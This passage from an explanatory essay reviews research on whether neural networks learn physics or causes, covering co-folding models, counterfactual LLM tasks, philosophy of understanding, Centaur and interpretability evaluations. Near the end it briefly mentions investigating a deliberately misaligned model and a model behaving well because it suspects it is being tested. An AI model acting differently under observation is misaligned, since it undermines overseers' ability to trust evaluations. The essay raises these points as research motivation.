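Liu and colleagues speculate that a model with the right mechanism would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. It could be tested by giving the planet a sudden push. Soon afterwards, the two-position network would have all the information it needs, while nearly all the positions available to the other network would still lie on the old ellipse. The theorem on robust agents gives some reason to expect that a model that handles many such changes has causal knowledge, but neither network had to handle any during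 training.

### Altered binding sites

Many drugs work by binding to a particular site on a protein. Biologists use co-folding models, which take a protein's amino acid sequence and a small molecule's chemical formula and predict the three-dimensional structure of the two together. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position. The best earlier result was 38%.

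Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether four of these models had learned why molecules bind. They started with a protein called CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They then changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP, in three ways:

- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the chemical groups that hold the ATP in place.
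- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

The models usually kept the ATP in or near its original site, sometimes with physically impossible overlaps between atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on MEK1, which wasn't. One model misplaced MEK1's molecule even before the changes. The other three placed it correctly at first and kept it in almost the same position after every change.

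The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 pairs of proteins and molecules. For the unaltered proteins, 78% of predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100 were correct. After the changes, 42% to 52% of such predictions still had the molecule in its original position. So AlphaFold 3 responded to many of the alterations but missed a large share of them while its confidence scores stayed high.

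These results count as errors only if the molecules would stop binding. Masters and colleagues checked this for CDK2 with detailed physical simulations. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the normal protein and never in the versions with bulky or dissimilar amino acids. But it was still bound 42% of the time in the glycine version, so a model that leaves it in place there isn't clearly wrong.

A model can also respond to a change that should make little difference. When the researchers attached one small chemical group to a glucose molecule, the model Chai-1 immediately moved the glucose out of its binding site. They describe this as the expected response, but in their simulation the altered glucose stayed bound 81% of the time.

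The journal's *Peer Review File* contains some good objections. One reviewer pointed out that developers designed these models for pairs known to bind, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they don't recognise pairs that don't bind. Another noted that the models' confidence fell on the altered proteins. The test on 285 pairs was partly a response to this, and it showed that the models could be highly confident in answers that weren't sensible.

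The researchers' reply to the reviewers also includes a result that complicates their interpretation. They tried two quick physics-based methods, and neither reliably detected the alterations. One predicted that ATP would bind more strongly to the site full of phenylalanine than to the original. Failing this test therefore doesn't prove that a method contains no physics, since rough approximations to the physics fail it too.

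The models' input may partly explain this. Most of them look up related proteins and use their sequences and structures as a guide. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so much of the input stays the same. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) compared AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold, which doesn't look up related proteins. They changed up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing changes that should be as disruptive as possible. With 40% changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for the average single-chain protein, while ESMFold's predictions had mostly diverged from its original ones.

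Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with the same model's prediction for the unaltered protein, so that comparison shows which model is more sensitive but not which is right. Their results for 15 proteins known to switch between folds are more informative, because experiments had already identified the parts of each protein where changes cause a switch. AlphaFold 3's predictions barely changed when the researchers altered those parts. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions directly with measured structures and reports limited accuracy for both AlphaFold 3 and a newer model, Boltz-2, especially when changing a single amino acid strongly disrupts the protein.

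Other recent evidence is more favourable. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 489 molecules that bind to a coronavirus protein, using previously unpublished structures. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional docking program that scores positions using simplified physics. Its accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a molecule resembled those in the training data, so it can't simply have been copying the positions of similar molecules.

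All 489 molecules bind at the same site, though, and databases already contained structures of this protein with other molecules attached. AlphaFold 3 did much worse when the protein changed shape. In 20 cases, a loop of the protein opened wide when the molecule bound, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. Kim and colleagues think these models learn specific patterns of interaction rather than a deeper representation of the physics.

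*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about Boltz-2. Hasyim developed a way to sample both the rare and common shapes that the model can produce. The shape changes were physically reasonable, but the model favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim describes this as "both learned physics and memorization", which sounds like the patchwork of partial rules that Freeborn expects to find in deep networks.

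### Altered rules

Researchers can test a language model by changing the rules of a familiar task and stating the new rules in the prompt. In base 10, 46 + 25 = 71. In base 9, where columns carry at nine instead of ten, the answer is 72, because 6 + 5 makes one nine with two left over. A person can apply the same procedure in either base if they understand addition, but not if they have only memorised sums.

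Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 pairs of tasks on this principle. They asked models to add in unusual bases, to run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They call the altered versions "counterfactual", in the broad sense of any what-if question.

A model might fail an altered task just because it misread the instructions. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easier question about each new rule, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, usually passed these checks.

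All four models still did substantially worse under the altered rules. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests familiarity mattered more than the difficulty of the sums. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

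But most scores under the altered rules were above chance, and models that did well on an ordinary task usually did well on its altered version too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist. They also accept that some altered tasks may simply be harder, and that people would probably do worse on them too if they had little time. The models tested are several generations old, so the size of the gaps is not evidence about current models.

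In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three newer language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a small test on orbits. For each of five solar systems, they provided a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The researchers told the models that a planet was orbiting the sun but called the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. The models had almost certainly seen Newton's law many times in training, but to use it here they first had to recognise that it applied.

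## What scientists can learn about the world from a model they cannot read

A model that fails tests like the ones with orbits and altered proteins can still help people learn about planets or proteins, just as a barometer helps them learn about the weather. But people know how a barometer works, and philosophers disagree about whether scientists can understand a phenomenon through a neural network when they can't follow how it reaches its answers.

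### Sullivan's link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that "link uncertainty" limits understanding more than opacity does. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan begins with a model that is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone, without institutional racism, could segregate a city. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, although every coin would have stayed where it was if only 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind.

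This is a how-possibly explanation, meaning it identifies something that *could* produce segregation. At first nobody had evidence that such preferences drive real people's moves, so the model did not explain why any actual city is segregated. Researchers found some limited evidence years later. Learning more about the model itself, such as the route of a particular coin or the programming language of a computer version, would not have provided that evidence.

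Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with melanoma, so the network can help them explain why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases, including schizophrenia, from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests reveals little about who will develop it. This suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
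- A third network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five photographs of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its creators hoped to support a theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation, but the network could be using grooming or the style of the photographs.

The networks differ in how much they help people understand, and Sullivan attributes this to the differing evidence for the link.

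The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because all three networks are opaque, as the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart pointed out in a reply. They also reject Sullivan's analogy with a climate scientist who uses a program to compute factorials without knowing how it works. The scientist can do this because everyone knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody can state the function that a network for recognising handwritten digits computes. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a full list of the network's answers would have 2^784 entries, or about 10^236.

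Räz and Beisbart add that evidence about the link and knowledge of the model are hard to separate. Someone who wants to rule out a misleading cue, like the timing of blood tests, has to find out what the network uses. Sullivan agrees that scientists need a general idea of how a model works, but thinks they can learn enough from how it was trained and from methods that highlight the parts of an image that affected its output. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan accepts that scientists need more transparency when the risks of a mistake are greater.

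Sullivan's argument is most convincing when scientists can already explain the phenomenon, which is also when they can learn least from the model. If dermatologists already know why a certain kind of mole is dangerous, they lose little by not knowing how the network recognises it. But if the network has found a pattern that no dermatologist knows about, they have to identify the pattern before they can learn anything about skin from it.

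### Beisbart's five conditions

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, considers a scientist who runs a neural network that correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm happened by means of the network, the scientist would have to meet five conditions, which Beisbart distils from several philosophical accounts:

1. The scientist has an explanation, which is an argument that leads to the storm, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
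2. The explanation is correct, at least in its main points.
3. The scientist accepts it.
4. The scientist can reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if the air had been drier.
5. The scientist has good reasons for accepting it.

The network provides a kind of argument: the temperature and pressure had certain values this morning, the atmosphere behaves as the network's function implies, so there will be a storm. But the claim about the atmosphere isn't a known law, and the scientist can't tell whether it breaks down into laws or causes. The scientist therefore has no explanation to accept or reason with.

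A conventional weather simulation is also too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, but its programmers know that it contains the relevant laws because they put the equations of fluid motion into it. Beisbart concludes that the real problem is that scientists lack a description of what the network does with its information about the weather, not that the network is complex. Better evidence for the link between the network and the weather wouldn't necessarily help, since it might show only that the network tracks correlations accurately.

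The scientist could explore what-if questions by changing the network's inputs. Beisbart doubts that this is enough for understanding, because the ability to answer those questions then belongs to the scientist and the computer together. The engineers in Deutsch's thought experiment were in a similar position when they asked the oracle about their spaceship.

In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the solar system, then used a search for formulas to extract Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The result was still a real achievement, because the researchers had not supplied the planets' masses or the formula for the force.

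Scientists can also learn about causes by running a model with and without a suspected cause among its inputs. Beisbart discusses a climate model, made of decision trees, that reproduced the observed warming when its inputs included human influences on the climate, but not when researchers left them out. This suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. The method works only if the model correctly relates its inputs to temperature, and if no cause missing from the model changes along with the input being tested. Such a comparison can go wrong, as with the ACE2 emulator, which overestimated how much carbon dioxide contributed to the warming near the ground.

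### Better predictions of the brain

In *Prediction vs. Understanding*, Chirimuuta argues that accuracy and understanding no longer go together in one area of neuroscience. Researchers in this area build decoders, which convert neural activity in the motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm.

An early decoder, from 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. It adds up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire faster. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires three times as fast as one that prefers "left", the arm moves about 18° to the left of straight down. Anyone can see that the arm would move further to the left if the second neuron fired faster. The decoder works surprisingly well, even though it makes false assumptions about how neurons respond and how their preferred directions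 are distributed.

In laboratory studies, decoders based on neural networks later gave faster and more accurate control, although Chirimuuta notes that they had not yet been proven in human trials. The builders of these decoders can't describe, even roughly, how a neuron's firing relates to the movement. Chirimuuta finds the same trend in models of vision. Early models, which added up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's field of view, predicted responses to dots and bars but not to natural scenes. Neural networks predict responses to natural scenes much better.

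Chirimuuta relies on de Regt's idea that scientists find a model intelligible if they can see its consequences without exact calculation. By that standard, trained networks may never become intelligible, because even if someone wrote out everything a network computes, the formula would have far too many terms for anyone to see how the output depends on them. Chirimuuta expects the same trade-off between prediction and intelligibility wherever a system is too complex for simple formulas and people want predictions outside the laboratory, but doesn't claim that it holds throughout science.

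The newer models can predict how a neuron would respond to a picture it has never been shown, a what-if question that the older models often got wrong. Chirimuuta leaves open whether this is enough for an explanation on Woodward's account. A patient who wants to control a robotic arm would have good reason to prefer the more accurate decoder, if it works as well outside the laboratory. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* suggests that the public would probably accept predictions without understanding if they led to treatments, but adds that general principles can be useful well outside the field where people discovered them. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about neurons in the visual cortex, for instance, inspired the image-recognising networks that Chirimuuta discusses.

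### From an explanation of the model to a claim about the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if interpretability methods improved enough to show exactly what a network relies on, they wouldn't establish what causes the phenomenon being modeled. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares the model's inner workings with those of the phenomenon.

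Their main example is a set of networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but an analysis showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images, which changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped separate them. At new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half.

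The explanation accurately showed which features the network used, but it did not distinguish the markers from lung damage. People recognised the markers as a false cue because they knew what radiologists look for.

Testing at every available hospital would still miss some false cues. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A network that detects posture would make the same predictions as one that detects disease. A sick patient lying like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, but someone would have to know enough to arrange this, or to look for a ward where everyone lies the same way.

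Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis about the world if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from similar systems or can be tested experimentally. An explanation that misdescribes the model might also inspire a good experiment by chance, but the model's accuracy would then be no reason to expect the hypothesis to be true.

### Centaur

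Centaur, a recent model from psychology, is very accurate, but nobody can read it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict what people do in psychology experiments.

Their dataset, Psych-101, describes 160 experiments in ordinary language, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. In many of the experiments, people repeatedly choose between options with uncertain rewards. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained Centaur to predict only the participants' responses.

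The researchers kept 10% of the participants for testing, then tried Centaur on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual response, so lower is better. Each percentage in the table is a score converted back into a typical probability.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
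|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

The new cover story changed a game about spaceships looking for treasure into one about magic carpets. The three-option test added a third option to a two-option task. Psych-101 contained tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model did little better than guessing on the three-option test, so it wasn't hard to beat.

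The logic questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, and Psych-101 contained no studies of logical reasoning. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but if every response was a choice among five options, as on the real test, giving each option an equal chance would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

### Whether Centaur follows the task

In most of these tests, Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices when it predicts the next one. If someone has picked the left-hand option nine times in a row, a model can predict the tenth choice quite well without any information about what the experiment is about.

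Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this possibility in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They gave Centaur some of the experiments without the instructions, without either the instructions or the task description, or with misleading instructions that told it which letter to output. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices better than the specialised models did. A model that followed the misleading instructions would have stopped predicting those choices. But Centaur did best with the original text, so its predictions depend at least partly on the task.

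The paper by Binz and colleagues contains some evidence on the other side. In one simulation, Centaur played a two-option game by continuing from its own earlier choices instead of a person's. It scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. This is better evidence than the new cover story, because a habit such as repeating the last choice would carry over from spaceships to carpets. In another study, participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Like the human participants, Centaur was much better at predicting people (64% correct) than the artificial agent (35%).

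A more direct test would change the instructions in a way that also changes what people do. If an experimenter asked people to pick the option with the *lowest* reward, most would reverse their choices, and a model that follows the instructions should reverse its predictions without being given any of their new choices.

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, however well it predicts. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and the same method could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur always performs the same task, continuing a story about a participant, even when the story changes. The paper accepts that Centaur may be a step towards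 increasingly accurate predictions of behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's choices indicates that a model's mechanisms resemble those behind the choices.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur, which predicts behaviour in many settings, as a first step towards a unified theory, and hope it will help people develop theories. They found that Centaur's internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity better after fine-tuning. This is some evidence that the model and the brain share structure, but a network can contain information that matches brain activity without processing it as the brain does. In Sullivan's terms, Centaur is strongly linked to what people choose but only weakly to how they choose it.

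### Using accuracy to improve a theory

Boge describes several ways to get from an opaque model to an understanding of a phenomenon in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*. One is to build a second, explanatory model that matches the opaque model's predictions. Scientists then need the opaque model only to show how much there is to explain and where existing theories fall short.

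In *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of the predictable variation a theory captures:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

Suppose a naive guess has an error of 1.0, a theory of choice has an error of 0.6, and no model using the same information could get below 0.5, because people facing the same choice don't all choose alike. The theory is then (1.0 − 0.6) / (1.0 − 0.5) = 80% complete. A researcher who didn't know the lowest achievable error might think the theory's error could fall by another 0.6, when it can fall by only 0.1.

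Researchers rarely know the best achievable error, so they estimate it with the most accurate flexible model they can train. If the flexible model reaches 0.5 but a better one could reach 0.4, the theory is really 67% complete. In the magic-carpet experiment, guessing between two options would score ln 2, about 0.69. If every choice had two options, Centaur's score of 0.51 implies that the specialised model was at most about 45% complete.

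Even a complete theory can be wrong about causes. The best possible rule for forecasting storms from a barometer's needle alone is 100% complete, although the needle doesn't cause storms. Completeness also depends on the choice of inputs, so a theory that is complete for one set may leave out something important that nobody recorded.

A flexible model can also show researchers *where* a theory goes wrong. Suppose a theory predicts that half of people will choose option A in some dilemma, and eight of the ten people who faced it did. The theory may have missed something, or the result may be luck. With thousands of dilemmas, hundreds of gaps that large would appear by chance. In *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths suggest comparing the theory with a flexible model instead of with the raw choices:

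1. Train a flexible model on a very large set of choices.
2. Fit the readable theory to the same choices.
3. Find the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Look for something those cases have in common, and add it to the theory.
5. Repeat until the theory predicts about as well as the flexible model.

If the flexible model also predicts an even split in the dilemma, the eight out of ten were probably due to chance. If it predicts 80%, other similar dilemmas support that figure, and the theory probably needs to change. Agrawal and colleagues used this method on a large collection of judgements about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident.

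Binz and colleagues used Centaur in the same way. In the experiment they studied, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. From the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated a candidate rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new model predicted about as well as Centaur and was still easy to read. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) cites this procedure as a route to more accurate explanatory models.

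The flexible model can mislead researchers if its advantage comes from something irrelevant, such as people's habit of repeating themselves. They therefore have to judge whether each change to the theory makes sense, and ideally test it in a new experiment. An opaque model may not always be necessary. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes psychological theories as short, readable programs. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best hand-made models, so the trade-off that Chirimuuta found in neuroscience may not apply to psychology experiments like these.

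Hofman, Watts and colleagues propose a wider scheme for the social sciences in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They sort research by whether it focuses on particular causes or on predicting outcomes, and by whether it covers situations like those in the data or situations that someone has changed. The leaflet for smokers can illustrate all four combinations:

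| | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on particular features or effects | Descriptive: do smokers who have read the leaflet quit more often? | Explanatory: does giving smokers the leaflet make them more likely to quit? |
| Focus on predicting outcomes | Predictive: which smokers will quit next year? | Integrative: how many smokers will quit if another country introduces the leaflet? |

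Hofman and colleagues think researchers have neglected the integrative kind, which combines the other aims. For example, researchers could run trials of the leaflet in several countries, fit a model to all but one of them, and predict the quit rates in the remaining country with and without the leaflet. A model that had only learned which smokers tend to quit could fail to predict the rate with the leaflet, even if it correctly predicted the rate without it. Showing that the leaflet works in one country wouldn't be enough either, because the effect might depend on the price of cigarettes or on how many people had already tried to quit.

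## Tests of whether anyone understands a trained model

Psychologists study Centaur mainly to learn about people. But anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, or how to correct its mistakes, needs to understand the model itself. This person can check what-if claims by rerunning the model, which is a large advantage over anyone who studies the weather or a patient.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think that nobody understands a network that recognises images, even though researchers can inspect every number in it and run any experiment on it. Researchers understand the code that defines the network well, and it can be fewer than 100 lines long. But the network stores what it has learned in millions of parameters, and nobody can say how those parameters distinguish a cat from a dog.

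Lillicrap and Kording think people can understand a system only if they have a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because it depends on many peculiar facts. For example, balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through their architecture and learning rule. Engineers can use that knowledge to help build networks for new tasks, but not to predict what a particular network will do.

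Someone can also predict a model's outputs without knowing what would change them. Suppose a bank uses a trained model to approve loans. A clerk who has seen thousands of its decisions can predict 95% of them from the applicants' postcodes. The model uses income, not postcodes, but income tends to be higher in some neighbourhoods than in others. If a refused applicant moved to a richer street on the same income, the clerk would wrongly expect the bank to approve the loan. A colleague who knew that only income mattered would get this right, even if they rarely saw applicants' incomes and so predicted ordinary decisions less accurately than the clerk.

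### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed an influential way to explain a single decision, called a counterfactual explanation. It describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision if everything else had stayed the same. Researchers usually look for the smallest such change.

Suppose the bank's model calculates a score from three variables and approves a loan if the score is at least 40:

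score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds. An applicant who earns £36,000, owes £4,000 and has been in the same job for two years scores 36 − 8 + 6 = 34, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant would have succeeded with an income of £42,000, a debt of £1,000 or four years in the job. To say which of these changes is smallest, we have to decide how many pounds are equivalent to a year in the job, and Páez notes in *Axe the X in XAI* that there is no principled way to do so.

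The bank would describe the model correctly if it told the applicant that an income of £42,000 would have been enough. But if the applicant then takes a new job at that salary, the years in the current job fall to zero, the score becomes 42 − 8 + 0 = 34, and the bank refuses again. The explanation assumed that everything else stayed the same, which the applicant could not arrange. Páez criticises many of these methods for treating a model's inputs as if they did not affect one another.

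Páez also objects that a counterfactual explanation tells people how to change the output, but not why it changes. Wachter and colleagues might accept this, since they wanted to help people act "rather than merely understand". But the applicant's new job shows that people can act badly because they don't understand the formula. Someone who understands it can see in advance that the job won't help. Counterfactual understanding is this ability to answer what-if questions about new changes. A single counterfactual explanation doesn't provide it, because the same explanation is true of many different formulas.

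Páez wrote in 2019 that changing a model's inputs and observing its decisions "is not genuine counterfactual reasoning". In Páez's view, genuine counterfactual reasoning uses knowledge of how the model works, and people who only test inputs can form only weakly supported generalisations, even if they test more of them.

This is a fair criticism of conclusions drawn from a few trials, but trials can also provide the knowledge Páez wants. If the bank reported scores and the applicant knew the formula was a weighted sum, three trials that each changed a different variable would reveal all the weights. Páez could point out that knowing the formula is a weighted sum is already knowledge of how the model works. The same 2019 paper describes adjusting a system's inputs as a way to begin understanding it, so the disagreement is mostly about how much someone can understand by this method alone.

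Some evidence suggests that explanations alone give people only a limited understanding of a model. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants who saw only counterfactual explanations did no better than those who saw none at identifying the decisive factor in a system's advice or predicting its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped participants identify the factor but not predict the advice. Páez also cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

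### Predicting the effect of a change

In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed judging explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, or how well they help an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. The loan explanation would do badly on this test, because someone who had only that explanation couldn't predict what the model would decide if the applicant paid off the debt.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) ran a test of this kind with people who had experience of machine learning. Participants looked at photographs in which a model had or had not detected a bus or train, and predicted whether blurring part of the picture would change the model's answer. Some also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected the answer.

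Participants were right 57% of the time without maps. With maps, the averages ranged from 54% to 68%, depending on the kind of map and when people saw it. None of the differences was statistically significant, even with an artificial map that the researchers had designed to reveal the answer. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also suggests that explanations can distract people. Most participants without maps mentioned that blurring didn't change the model's answer when it had found no bus or train, compared with about one in eight of those with ordinary maps.

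Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a much larger test from odd behaviour that language models show in ordinary use. Their method, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Sample. Give a language model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
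3. Investigate. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collect new responses to each version, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify. Have an independent judge, also a language model, score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters to a and b.

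The other experiments helped narrow down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong 57% of the time. A comment explaining what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to 73%, and removing the rest of the program didn't lower it at all. The agent concluded that names suggesting a range cause the mistake. This explains Gemma's behaviour but not the computation behind it, and Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" only in the behavioural sense.

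They turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out edits with effects in between, which makes the labels more reliable. With 30 responses to each version, the standard error of the difference between two rates can be as large as 13 points, so many labels for changes near 30 points would have been wrong. The false claims were plausible because the agent had chosen to try each edit.

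### Three tools that didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to evaluate three tools for reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one part to write the description and another to reconstruct the activation from it.
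- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the predictor, read a conversation and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could use one of the tools up to five times before answering. The researchers compared these predictions with those it made from the conversation alone, and repeated the test with two other predictors. The table shows the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

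| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B.

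The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed, but explicitly connected them for only 3 of 479 true claims.

One failure shows why the connection matters. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied this name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of a different tool. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. Opus inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, so it wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

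These tools had done well in earlier tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with a natural-language autoencoder were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such tests are easier because a behaviour deliberately trained into a model often shows up as a concept absent from the prompt. When Gemma misreads a function, the cause is already in the prompt, where the predictor can read it.

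Without any tools, the predictors reached an AUC of about 0.81, so a strong language model can often predict how Gemma will respond to an edit with no information about Gemma's activations. Nobody knows how much better a predictor could do, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

Anyone with access to Gemma could run that prompt and skip the prediction. Karvonen and colleagues therefore present the test as a stand-in for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. A tool that fails on questions with known answers is harder to trust on questions that can't be checked this way. The test covers only behaviour that someone can explain with an edit to the prompt, and it excludes tools that alter activations, because using them would come close to running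 the experiment. So the result doesn't show that looking inside a model is useless.

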